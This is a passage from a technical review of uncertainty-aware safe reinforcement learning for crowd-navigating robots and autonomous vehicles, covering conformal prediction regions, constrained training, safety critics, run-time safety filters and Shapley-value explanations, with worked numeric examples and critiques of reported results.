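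The limit applies to an average over training episodes, so it allows a few very bad episodes if the rest are good. It is not guaranteed to hold in a different crowd. After training, the policy is fixed and only the circles continue to adapt.

### What the estimates and the constraint added

Yao and colleagues trained two reduced versions of their agent for comparison. One received no uncertainty estimates, and the other received them as input but had no cost constraint. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs, with 1,250 test episodes, and the average time to the goal in successful episodes.

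| Agent | Training conditions | Rushing people | Groups | Time in training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No estimates | 92.67% | 74.19% | 71.07% | 12.89 s |
| Estimates as input only | 94.08% | 76.96% | 83.12% | 13.35 s |
| Estimates as input and in the constraint | 96.93% | 87.17% | 94.13% | 17.54 s |

In the "rushing" test, a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 m/s. In the "groups" test, people walked in tight clusters. According to the paper's text, the agent that received estimates only as input fell below 76% with groups, but the paper's table lists 83.12% for that agent and 71.07% for the one without estimates. The figures here are from the table. A third test used a different model of pedestrians' walking behaviour and was easier for all three agents.

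Using the estimates only as input raised the success rate by just 1.4 percentage points in training conditions and 2.8 with rushing people. It added 12 points with groups, but success there varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the true gain could be much smaller. The effect was probably weak because an agent learns to use an input only if doing so increases its return in training. The training crowd always followed the same rules, so the circles probably carried little extra information about danger, and the policy had little practice with very large ones. With the constraint, the cost depends directly on the size of the circles, so a policy that ignored them would have to exceed the cost limit or stay far from everyone.

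However, the comparison does not establish that the estimates caused the gain from the constraint, because it lacks an agent trained with the same constraint but with circles of a fixed size. Such an agent might also have learned to keep its distance. The full method did about as well when a rule that everyone keeps walking at their current velocity replaced the neural forecaster, with success rates of 96.03%, 87.07% and 94.51%. The circles may have made up for the cruder forecasts, or the robot may have stayed far enough away that the forecasts mattered little.

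The full method also took 36% longer to reach the goal than the agent without estimates, so some of its safety comes from plain caution. Yao and colleagues varied the cost limit to examine this, using one training run per limit:

| Cost limit | Success | Collisions | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 96.96% | 2.80% | 18.52 s |
| 0.6 | 96.72% | 3.04% | 16.16 s |
| 0.8 | 94.56% | 5.44% | 13.60 s |
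| 1.2 | 93.76% | 6.24% | 12.97 s |

At a limit of 0.8, the constrained agent was about as fast and as successful as the agent with estimates as input only, so in familiar crowds the constraint seems mainly to trade speed for safety. Raising the limit from its strictest value to 0.6 saved more than two seconds with almost no loss of success, so the strictest limit was not clearly the best. The paper does not compare limits for rushing people or groups, where the constraint made the largest difference. Slowness alone does not ensure safety, since a conventional planner that also included uncertainty in its costs took 19.09 seconds and succeeded in only 73.76% of episodes. The full method did not freeze, and it ran out of time in fewer than 0.2% of episodes.

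The behaviour of the training crowd mattered even more than the constraint. When trained among pedestrians who made way for the robot, the full method succeeded in 99.07% of tests with such pedestrians, but in only 50.48% of tests with pedestrians who ignored the robot. The robot mistakenly relied on people stepping aside. The circles could not be expected to prevent this, because they measure how well the robot forecasts people's movements, and someone who walks straight on may be very easy to forecast.

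The team also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace, without retraining it. The robot slowed for a crossing pedestrian and passed behind them, but this was a demonstration with no success rates. When a person stood still behind the robot, their circle shrank to almost nothing within about three seconds.

### Ellipses instead of circles

A pedestrian who walks faster than forecast causes an error along the direction of walking. A circle that is large enough to contain this error also extends to the sides, where it blocks space that the robot could use. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, use ellipses instead. Their method collects each pedestrian's past forecast errors and calculates a matrix S, which describes the direction and proportions of the ellipse but not its size. It then measures each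 new error e as

δ = √(eᵀS⁻¹e)

An error along the ellipse's long axis gives a smaller δ than an equally large error to the side. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a limit τ on δ, as it adjusts the radius of a circle. The area of the ellipse is πτ². If the ellipse is four times as long as it is wide and τ is 0.5 m, it reaches 1 m forwards and 0.25 m sideways, and covers 0.79 m². A circle that reached equally far forwards would cover 3.14 m².

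Li and colleagues also changed how training enforces the cost limit. Their multiplier λ, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, depends on the CVaR of episode costs, here the average over the worst 5% of episodes. If 95 episodes cost 2 each and five cost 30 each, the average cost is 3.4 but the CVaR is 30. The average is below their limit of 8, but the CVaR exceeds it, so λ increases. CVaR affects only this weight, and the policy update still uses expected costs.

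They retested Yao and colleagues' method alongside their own. In training conditions, the older method succeeded in 97.28% of episodes, close to its original result, and theirs succeeded in 97.76%. The table shows success rates in three kinds of crowd not used in training.

| Crowd | Method of Yao and colleagues | New training with circles | New training with ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast streams crossing the robot's route | 70.64% | 72.32% | 77.68% |
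| Streams merging in a narrow area | 77.36% | 80.64% | 84.80% |
| Most people speeding up during the episode | 69.76% | 74.48% | 75.44% |

The older method failed in 23% to 30% of episodes. These crowds were probably harder than those in the original tests, but a real crowd could also be harder. Ellipses helped most when people moved in streams, and added only one point when the main change was in speed. The gain from the new training cannot be credited to CVaR alone, because the cost function also changed.

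In the crossing and merging crowds, coverage one and two steps ahead averaged 73% to 85% for circles and 79% to 88% for ellipses, below the 90% target. Ten seconds into the crossing scenario, the one-step circles contained 52% of the true positions, and the ellipses 74%. One reason is that the software caps the size of the regions to keep the robot moving. The ellipses achieved their higher coverage with 60% less area on average (0.352 m² instead of 0.885 m²).

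Smaller regions reduced over-caution. In the merging crowd, the average time to the goal fell from 31.7 to 27.2 seconds. The robot collided less often but intruded more on people's future paths, spending 6.1% of its time in them, up from 4.3%. Both methods apply the cost only to forecasts up to two steps ahead, which is half a second in this simulator. A person in the fast streams covers about 0.9 m in that time, so any earlier avoidance has to come from the rest of the training.

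### Protection levels from satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has an established way to decide whether a position estimate is good enough to use. *Integrity monitoring* compares a *protection level*, an upper bound on the error at a chosen confidence, with an *alert limit*, the largest error that the application can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system raises an alert. Zhang, Wang and Wen, in *EIRM-RL*, adapt this idea to a ground robot that navigates by camera. They combine three sources of uncertainty:

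PL = k√(σ²_bias + σ²_noise + σ²_model)

The bias term covers systematic sensor errors such as drift, and the noise term covers random ones. The model term measures how much predictions of the next state differ across an ensemble of networks. For 95% confidence, k is 1.96.

Suppose the three terms for a position error are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.30 m. The protection level is 0.78 m, which is acceptable if the alert limit is 1 m. If the networks' disagreement rises from 0.30 to 0.50 m, the protection level becomes 1.11 m and the robot should become more careful. An engineer could tell from the three terms that the cause was an unfamiliar situation and not a faulty sensor.

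Training then limits a risk that combines the protection level with c, the predicted probability of a safety violation:

risk = w(1 − PL/AL) + (1 − w)c

Here AL is the alert limit and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula as printed has the wrong sign. In the example, 1 − PL/AL falls from 0.22 to −0.11 as the uncertainty grows, so the robot could reduce its calculated risk by seeking unfamiliar situations. The first term was presumably meant to increase with PL/AL.

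The comparison with the alert limit is also harder to interpret than in satellite navigation. The alert limit comes from the clearance around the robot, but the robot's state consists largely of features that a network extracts from camera images, which have no physical unit. Zhang and colleagues report that their method had more successes and fewer collisions than other safe reinforcement-learning methods, in simulation and in real environments.

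### When the cost estimate is uncertain

Constrained training usually relies on a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of each action. If the critic underestimates the cost, the policy will take too many risks. Some designers therefore use a *conservative* safety critic, which is trained to overestimate costs. But if nearly every action has a high estimated cost, the policy cannot distinguish the safer ones, and learning can stall.

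Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, concentrate the overestimation where the critic knows little. Their Uncertain Safety Critic calculates an uncertainty for each training example:

u = gᵀ(Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹g

Here g describes how the critic's estimate for that example would change with each of the critic's parameters, the sum covers all examples in the current batch, and δI is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. Roughly, u is small if many other examples affect the same parameters and large if few do. If 100 examples all depended equally on a single parameter, u would be about 0.01 for each. If only one example depended on a parameter, its u could be close to 1.

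The weight of the overestimation is log(1 + u), doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. In this illustration, the weight is 0.01 for a common, low-cost example and 1.39 for a rare, high-cost one. The printed training formula seems to raise the cost of recorded actions and lower the cost of untried alternatives. The text describes the opposite, so the formula may contain a sign error.

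A second step tries to reduce the uncertainty by training the critic on artificial costs for the most uncertain examples. The method estimates each cost from similar examples that the critic predicts confidently, and it limits the size of each update in case the estimates are wrong. They could be dangerously wrong where a small hazard lies between two safe places, because interpolation would make the hazard look safe.

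Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, but this figure comes from one simulated task, in which a car has to press the correct button and avoid hazards. With their new critic, the average cost during training was 6.01, compared with 9.50 for an agent that had no safety mechanism. The conservative critic had a slightly lower cost, 5.57, but it also had a lower reward, 5.48 compared with 6.38 for the new critic.

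After training, the team ran each agent ten times. The table shows the results for the button task and a version with more hazards, both with a cost limit of 5.

| Safety critic | Cost, fewer hazards | Success, fewer hazards | Cost, more hazards | Success, more hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 90% | 31.3 | 100% |
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 50% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Conservative | 7.9 | 70% | 14.1 | 80% |
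| Uncertainty-weighted | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 | 100% |

With an ordinary critic, the agent in the harder task incurred no cost but never pressed the right button. Cost alone would rank it as the safest agent in the table. The uncertainty-weighted critic got the agent to act, but its costs were about three times the limit. It also exceeded the limit in two of the other four tasks. Costs varied widely between runs, so ten runs give only a rough comparison, but a vehicle averaging three times its permitted cost would not be acceptable.

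### Pessimistic value targets

An agent learns from targets that include the value of the next situation. If that value depends on what another driver does, a wrong prediction of the driver's intentions makes the target wrong too. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the target more pessimistic as the driver becomes harder to predict.

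A network gives each nearby human driver a probability for each of five actions: keeping speed, accelerating, braking, and changing lane to the left or right. The spread of these probabilities is their *entropy*, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero if one action is certain. The method averages the entropies of all nearby drivers, with more weight on closer ones, to get a single uncertainty ε. The target is then

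y = r + γ min E_Q[V]

where V is the value of the next situation and the minimum covers all probability distributions Q that differ from the prediction by at most ε. In effect, the method may move a share ε of the probability from good outcomes to bad ones.

Suppose a driver will stay in lane with probability 90%, which leads to a value of 10, or cut in with probability 10%, which leads to a value of −10. The ordinary expected value is 8. The entropy of this prediction is 0.33 with natural logarithms, so the method can raise the probability of cutting in to about 43%, which lowers the expected value to 1.5. If the probability of staying in lane were 99%, the expected value would fall only from 9.8 to 8.7.

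The pessimism can easily become extreme. Three equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.1, and once ε reaches 1 the method may move all the probability to the worst outcome. The software checks only a sample of possible actions, which may reduce the effect. This pessimism may help explain why the method's cars were the slowest among aggressive drivers in SUMO, a traffic simulator. They took 20.9 time steps to reach their destination, compared with 18.2 for a standard reinforcement-learning method and 19.5 for a rule-based controller. Among cautious drivers they were the fastest, at 11.4 steps. In both kinds of traffic, they accelerated and braked more gently than cars using either alternative.

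In the main tests, on roads with two, three and four lanes, the cars completed every trip without a collision. Two learning methods that treated predicted intentions as certain succeeded in 91% to 100% of trips. When Cheng and colleagues kept the predictions but removed the pessimistic target, fewer cars arrived successfully. The rule-based controller also succeeded in every trip, so the method's advantage over it was in comfort and, on the wider roads, speed.

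Cheng and colleagues prove that mispredicted intentions can change the expected value by at most 2ε(V_max − V_min), where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest possible values. The proof assumes that the true probabilities differ from the predicted ones by no more than ε. An ε based on entropy cannot ensure this, because entropy measures how undecided a prediction is rather than how wrong it is. If the network is certain that a driver will stay in lane, ε is zero and the target contains no pessimism, even if the driver then cuts in. Conformal circles grow after such mistakes, but this ε would stay small until someone retrained or recalibrated the network.

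### Asking an expert during training

To learn, an agent has to try unfamiliar actions, many of which end in collisions. An expert can take over at difficult moments, but an agent that relies on the expert too much will not learn to drive alone. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) use the agent's uncertainty to determine when it asks the expert.

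Their simulated car crosses intersections without traffic lights in CARLA. It uses a camera and a laser scanner, whereas the truck received exact positions. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. The expert is CARLA's rule-based driving software, which has access to the exact state of all traffic and is available only during training.

The agent uses an ensemble that, like the risk-averse ensemble of Li, Yu and colleagues, estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the worst outcomes, but it averages the epistemic estimate over all actions. The agent asks for advice when either estimate exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values. This avoids a fixed threshold, which would be hard to set because uncertainty changes during training. But a percentile is relative, so with a threshold at the 90th percentile, about one step in ten would still exceed it once the uncertainty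 had levelled off, however good the agent had become.

When the agent asks for help, the expert drives for several steps, and the agent must then drive alone for several steps before it can ask again. The agent learns from the expert's actions as it does from its own, with the same rewards, so it can eventually outperform the expert. The table shows success rates for agents tested without the expert at two traffic densities, given as shares of the simulator's maximum density.

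| Training | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67% | 55% |
| One step of advice at a time, up to 50% of training | 67% | 53% |
| Five steps at a time, up to 25% of training | 69% | 58% |
| Five steps at a time, up to 50% of training | 74% | 61% |
| Five steps at a time, up to 75% of training | 64% | 47% |

Advising the agent for single steps brought no clear gain, probably because it cannot learn a whole manoeuvre from one corrected action. Too much advice led to worse performance than no advice. The team also tested a rule that ended the expert's turn early if the agent's own action was likely to be better. When advice was allowed for up to 75% of training, this rule raised the success rate at the lower density from 64% to 72%, but it brought no benefit when the limit was 50%.

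The best agent still failed in a quarter of the episodes at the lower density, and the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. It is also unclear how much the timing of the advice contributed, because the experiments did not include an agent that received five-step advice at random moments.

Abouelazm and colleagues also used the aleatoric estimate after training. The car braked to a stop whenever the estimate exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. The success rate rose from 74% to 76% at the lower density and from 61% to 67% at the higher one. At the higher density, the braking rule added slightly more than the expert's advice had.

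## Checking or replacing actions at run time

After training, Abouelazm and colleagues added a braking rule that changes the car's actions without changing its policy. The truck's trained policy also stays the same, but the truck switches to a fallback policy when the variance exceeds a limit. Such designs suit policies that engineers cannot retrain, and they let people inspect the safety decision. The designs differ in what triggers an intervention and in what happens when no available action is safe.

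### A filter around a trained policy

A *predictive safety filter* checks where a proposed action would lead and changes it if necessary. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, built one for a published policy that steers a simulated robot among other moving agents. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

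1. The policy proposes an action, and a simulation continues the policy for seven steps (0.7 seconds) to find the path the robot would take.
2. A neural network forecasts the other agents' positions over the same seven steps.
3. Conformal prediction supplies an error radius for each step, calculated in advance from recorded runs.
4. The filter outputs a path that stays as close as possible to the proposed one but keeps the robot at least 0.5 m outside every circle.
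5. The robot carries out the first action of that path, and the procedure starts again.

If the radius is 0.4 m, the robot must stay at least 0.9 m from the forecast position. This keeps it at least 0.5 m from the agent's true position as long as the forecast is off by no more than 0.4 m.

The table shows results from 1,000 runs with four other agents. The rule-based controller is ORCA, a cautious conventional method. The team trained a separate filter for it.

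| Controller | Collisions | Timeouts | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| Learned policy with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| Rule-based controller | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| Rule-based controller with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter prevented about 80% of the learned policy's collisions and reduced timeouts, but the rule-based controller collided less often without any filter. A version that assumed normally distributed forecast errors kept the robot further from the others, and the robot took 10.1 seconds to reach its goal.

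Strawn and colleagues had 10 collisions in 1,000 runs, which is not good evidence for their guarantee, although they point out that it matches their chosen risk of 1%. They spread the 1% over 80 time steps with a union bound, which leaves 0.0125% for each step. A finite radius at that level requires at least 7,999 calibration runs, and they had 1,000, so their formula gives an infinite radius. The robot still reached its goal, so the experiments presumably used a less strict setting.

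The filter is also a neural network. Its training replaces the ban on entering circles with a penalty, which is added to the penalty for leaving the proposed path, so the filter's output can cut slightly into a circle to stay closer to the policy. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the filter satisfies its constraints. If the circles block every path, the network still outputs an action without warning that it is unsafe, whereas a path-search algorithm would at least report that it had found no path.

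The guarantee also assumes that the robot does not influence how the others move. A 0.7-second forecast is long enough only for slow robots. For example, a truck travelling at 15 m/s needs 5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s².

### When no action passes the check

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, designed their system for crowds in which a safe path may not exist. A form of adaptive conformal inference sets the error radii. A conventional planner then proposes a path, with a penalty instead of a ban for entering the error regions, so it always finds one. A separate check accepts the path only if, for every tracked pedestrian and each of the next 12 steps,

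gap to the forecast position ≥ required clearance + error radius + reserve

If the path fails, the system applies the same check to a short list of alternatives, such as holding, slowing down, and braking in a straight line or a turn. It uses safety margin, speed and smoothness to choose among those that pass. If none passes, the robot brakes as hard as its limits allow, and the system logs that it had no certified action unless the braking path passes the check. The check would work equally well on paths from a learned policy, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

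They prove a limit on how often the robot gets closer to someone than the required clearance:

share of steps with too little clearance ≤ δ + r + m + u

Here δ is the target miss rate of the forecasts, r is a term that shrinks over time, m is the share of steps with an undetected pedestrian, and u is the share with no certified action. With δ at 10%, m at 2% and u at 5%, the limit is 17% plus r. The formula usefully makes the system's failures explicit, but r shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the value r has after 10,000 steps takes about 100 million steps. The robot can measure u itself, but it can't count pedestrians it failed to detect, so engineers would have to estimate m from labelled recordings. At the truck's intersection, a car behind the obstacle counts toward m, and no filter of this kind draws a region around it.

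The radii also grow with the size of the crowd, because the method calibrates the combined error of all tracked pedestrians. If 12 pedestrians each have an error of 0.2 m, the combined error is 0.2 × √12, or about 0.69 m, and each pedestrian gets a radius large enough to cover it.

In simulated crowds of 12, the robot reached its goal in 80% to 100% of runs and collided in at most 10%, but each figure comes from only ten runs. An earlier planner that built adaptive conformal regions into its constraints was often too cautious. Against eight oncoming pedestrians, it averaged 102 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never reached the goal in time.

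The evidence for the check itself is weaker. With eight pedestrians, adding it raised the average closest distance from 0.52 to 0.56 m and the travel time from 26.8 to 28.8 seconds. This 4 cm gain is no larger than the variation between runs. Replacing the mild penalties with near-prohibitive ones gave a distance of 0.65 m but a travel time of 46.8 seconds. The team also ran the system on a four-legged robot but did not report success rates. They also did not report how often the robot had no certified action, and the limit means little without that number.

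### Checking a policy before use

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, do the checking before deployment. *Reachability analysis* works out which states a system could get to. Their version trains a model to predict the next state, then uses 1,000 recorded runs of the policy to calculate an error region around the predicted state at each future step. For 2,000 new starting states, it checks whether any region within the next K steps contains an unsafe state. If a fraction v of the starting states pass, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least

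(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where N is the number of starting states, α is the miss rate of the regions and δ allows for an unlucky sample. Ma and colleagues used an α of 10% and a δ of 5%. The square root is then 0.03, so even if every starting state passes, the result is 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 83%. A vehicle with that guarantee could still fail in one run out of six. Stricter settings and more data would raise the figure.

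The method also uses the regions during training, to favour policies that it can verify for longer. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the resulting policy kept a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while policies from five other methods lost theirs after 20. The seven simulated settings also included a car that had to stay within 0.7 m of the centre of its lane. In the drone tasks, two competing methods had similarly long guarantees, but only because their drones learned to barely move.

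The proof assumes that the policy observes the full state and that future runs start under the same conditions as the sampled ones. It also requires the regions to have the chosen coverage for every starting state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average. With average coverage, the formula would have to subtract α from v instead of multiplying v by 1 − α. If half the starting states passed, this change would lower the bound from 45% to 40%, before the other corrections.

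| | Safety filter of Strawn and colleagues | CoCoNav | Conformal reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the check | Every step | Every step | Before deployment |
| Guarantee | Probability of keeping a minimum distance | Limit on the long-run share of steps with too little clearance | Probability of staying safe for K steps |
| Main assumptions | Others do not react to the robot; the filter obeys its constraints | Someone can estimate how often pedestrians go undetected | Full observation; the same starting conditions |
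| If no action is safe | Outputs an action without a warning | Brakes and logs the step | No run-time response |

### Slowing down in steps

A vehicle can also respond to uncertainty by degrees. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* describes a student racing car on which a neural network classifies the track ahead from a camera image. The seven classes are straight and easy, medium or hard turns to either side. The car's controller reduces the speed requested by a conventional planner according to the entropy of this classification:

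| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% |

Anyone can look up why the car slowed down, but the thresholds are permissive. Entropy over seven classes cannot exceed 1.95 in natural units or 2.81 in bits, so the thresholds must be in bits. Four equally likely classes have an entropy of 2 bits, which leaves the car at the full requested speed. If the network splits its probability equally between a hard left and a hard right, the entropy is only 1 bit, and the car still does not slow down. Entropy does not depend on how serious the possible mistakes would be. The speed also drops from full to zero over a range of just 0.4 bits, so small fluctuations in the classification could make the car jerk.

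On a normal track, the real car stayed close to the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed for tighter or more confusing sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for long periods and often nearly stopped. The team recorded speeds but did not measure whether the car left the track less often.

### Acting, asking or learning

Slowing down gives a system more time but may not resolve its uncertainty. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) choose the system's response according to the cause of the uncertainty. Their robot arm's policy learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement. The policy generates ten possible action sequences, and a second network predicts their outcomes. A vision-language model describes each outcome in words, then assigns probabilities to the distinct outcomes and to "none of the above". Conformal prediction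 keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold, with a target of including all the correct options 85% of the time.

If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. For example, a robot told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side" needs to know whether the user is left-handed. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy probably cannot do the task, so the robot asks a person to take over and later trains a small additional network on the corrections.

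Yuan and colleagues tested this with 20 ambiguous instructions to put a cup in one of two bins. An earlier system without calibration chose a wrong action in 40% of trials. With calibration and the ability to ask questions, the robot chose a wrong action in 10% and correctly asked for help in another 25%. After training on the corrections, it no longer asked for help, and its success rate rose from 65% to 80%. But wrong actions also rose from 10% to 20%, so training had replaced some requests for help with mistakes.

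The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. Asking also takes time. A robot arm can wait, but a truck at 15 m/s would travel 75 m if a remote operator needed five seconds to answer, so a vehicle would usually have to stop before asking.

### A readable model that decides when the policy acts

These designs mostly let the learned policy act unless something seems wrong. *Hierarchical Framework for Interpretable and Probabilistic Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) reverses this. Its example is aircraft engine maintenance, using simulated data from NASA. A *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model that infers a condition that can't be observed directly, assigns the engine to one of 15 health states from its sensor readings and operating conditions. While the engine is far from failure, a default action applies,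 which here is to keep it running. Near failure, the learned policy decides whether to replace the engine now or wait for another flight.

In a test with six operating conditions, no engine failed before its replacement, which came 6.4 flight cycles early on average. A policy that used raw sensor data in all states let 20% of engines fail. Another policy, which received the hidden Markov model's probabilities as input in all states, had no failures but replaced engines 23 cycles early, so limiting the policy to the critical states seems to have helped.

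Engineers can also interpret the states. Abbas and colleagues matched some states to stages such as "normal" and "failure". They linked one failure state to fan wear and another to compressor wear by finding which sensors mattered most. They call these links hypotheses because the data do not record which engine had which fault.

The design assumes that the hidden Markov model always identifies the state correctly. If the model misses an approaching failure, the system continues the default action without using the policy. By contrast, when a safety filter misses a danger, the policy may still avoid it.

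### One step at the intersection

Suppose that the truck is driving at 10 m/s and its front is 20 m from the crossing road. A car on that road is 65 m from the truck's path and approaching at 15 m/s. The policy proposes "go". A filter like CoCoNav's, with a required clearance of 5 m and no reserve, could then produce this record:

| Action | Truck clears the road after | Car's forecast distance at that time | Error radius | Margin | Result |
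|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (proposed) | 3.4 s | 13.8 m | 10 m | −1.2 m | Rejected |
| Cruise | 4.0 s | 5.0 m | 12 m | −12.0 m | Rejected |
| Stop | Does not enter | – | – | Stops 3.3 m short | Executed |

The margin for "go" is 13.8 − 10 − 5 = −1.2 m. An engineer can see that uncertainty caused the override, since "go" would have passed with an error radius of 8.8 m or less. The record does not show why the policy proposed "go" or why the car was hard to forecast.

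This is also the truck's last chance to stop. If the radius had been 8 m and the filter had allowed "go", then one second later the truck would be moving at 11 m/s with 9.5 m left, and would need about 20 m to stop. If the car then accelerates, "go" may fail the check, and braking would leave the truck standing in the car's path. In that case no action passes, and automatic braking, which is sensible for a slow robot in a crowd, could be the worst choice. The filter would need a different rule, such as taking the action with the largest margin. Some filters avoid the problem by allowing an action only if a safe stop remains possible after it. But a vehicle crossing a road always reaches a point after which it can no longer stop safely, so its margin must cover whatever the other driver might do from then on.

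### What the policy loses

This kind of filter is much easier to verify than a policy, because engineers can test a few inequalities without understanding the network that proposed the action. They can also replace the policy and keep the filter, as long as they recalibrate the error radii.

The drawback is that the policy never learned to work with the filter. After the override, the truck is standing 3.3 m from the crossing road. If the truck rarely stopped there in training, the policy's Q-values for that position are unreliable. The policy might propose "go" every second and have every proposal rejected until the car has passed, so that the filter, in effect, controls the truck. It might also keep choosing "stop" on an empty road. Interruptions also add time, and the filter of Strawn and colleagues made the average run about 10% longer.

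Training the policy with the filter switched on would make these situations familiar, but if the filter prevents every collision during training, the policy may not learn to avoid them and would then be more dangerous whenever the filter failed. Penalising each override during training would reduce this risk. For a policy that engineers cannot retrain, a high share of overridden actions is a warning sign. If the filter corrects the policy once in a thousand steps, the policy still operates mostly under the conditions it learned in, but this is probably no longer true if the filter corrects it every fifth step.

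## Explaining why the agent is uncertain and what that changed

An engineer can use the filter's record at the intersection to check that uncertainty caused the override. Most explanations are harder to check. "The truck stopped because the other car was hard to forecast" may sound plausible, but it is faithful only if both something about the car raised the uncertainty estimate and the higher estimate made the truck stop.

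The claim about the action is easier to test because engineers can rerun the decision with a different estimate and change nothing else. For example, the crowd robot of Yao and colleagues receives error radii as inputs, so engineers could set every radius to 0.1 m and recompute the robot's velocity. If the robot still slows down, the radii did not cause the slowdown at that moment.

This test has two weaknesses. A network may respond strangely to combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, such as a tiny radius around an erratic runner. The estimates may also have shaped the policy during training, so that the robot keeps its distance from everyone regardless of the current radii. Detecting this effect would require a second policy trained without the estimates.

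### Shapley values

To test the claim about the cause, engineers need to know how much each input feature, such as a car's speed, contributed to the estimate. A common way to calculate this is with *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint result fairly among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order. The second party to join always creates the majority, so it gets all the credit. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only 2 seats.

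The general formula for player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], summed over all groups C without i

n is the number of players, |C| is the size of group C and v(C) is the result it achieves. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C join before i. The values add up to the difference between the result with all players and the result with none, and a player that never changes the result gets zero.

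To explain a neural network, researchers treat its features as players and define v(C) as the network's output when only the features in C are known. They usually average this output over likely values of the other features.

What a Shapley value explains depends on which output it is computed for. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and its predictions of those outcomes. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), showed that Shapley values for a value function explain only its predictions, not the agent's performance. Suppose a truck has an expected return of 8 at a red light and 10 at a green one. If the colour is unknown and each is equally likely, the prediction is 9, so the colour red contributes −1 to the prediction. But a truck that could not see the light might drive on and collide, for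 a return of −10. In that case, seeing the red light would add 18 to the truck's performance.

### Splitting the uncertainty

*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt et al., 2026) uses Shapley values to explain an agent's uncertainty instead of its chosen action. This requires the agent's output for every group of visible features, but an ordinary agent never trains on partial observations. The usual solution is to train a second network to imitate the agent when some features are masked. The explanations then describe the second network, which may differ from the agent.

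*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists more than 30 works that train a readable imitation of a policy, such as a decision tree. An imitation that matches a policy in 95% of situations could still be wrong in the rare ones that lead to accidents.

EXPOSURE avoids a separate imitation by training one network with random features masked. The network has three parts:

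1. An encoder turns the visible features into a *belief*, a probability distribution over compact descriptions of the situation.
2. A second part uses the belief to predict the mean and variance of the return for each action.
3. A decoder fills in likely values for the masked features.

The agent acts on the full observation, and the explanations come from the same network with some features masked. The method then divides the variance of the return G into two parts, using the law of total variance:

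Var(G | visible) = Var(Q | visible) + E[Var(G | all features) | visible]

Here Q is the expected return when all features are known. The first part is *observational* uncertainty, which comes from the masked features. The second is *inherent* uncertainty, which remains even when the agent has its full observation.

Suppose one feature of a vehicle's observation reports whether the next lane is clear, and the method masks this feature. The lane is equally likely to be clear or occupied. A lane change has a return of 10 if the lane is clear, and 10 or −10 with equal odds if it is occupied.

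| Lane | Probability | Mean return | Variance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| Occupied | 50% | 0 | 100 |

The two means are each 5 away from their average, so the observational part is 5² = 25. The inherent part is the average of 0 and 100, which is 50. The total is 75.

If the method reveals that the lane is occupied, the observational part falls from 25 to 0 but the inherent part rises from 50 to 100, so the total rises from 75 to 100. EXPOSURE counts reductions in uncertainty as positive, so the lane's Shapley values are +25 for the observational part and −50 for the inherent part. An explanation that gave only the total of −25 would hide something useful the agent has learned, which is that the outcome of the lane change is inherently uncertain.

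The method also explains a third quantity, the entropy of the belief about the masked features. If the colour of a nearby car is masked, this entropy includes uncertainty about the colour, even though the colour has no effect on the return.

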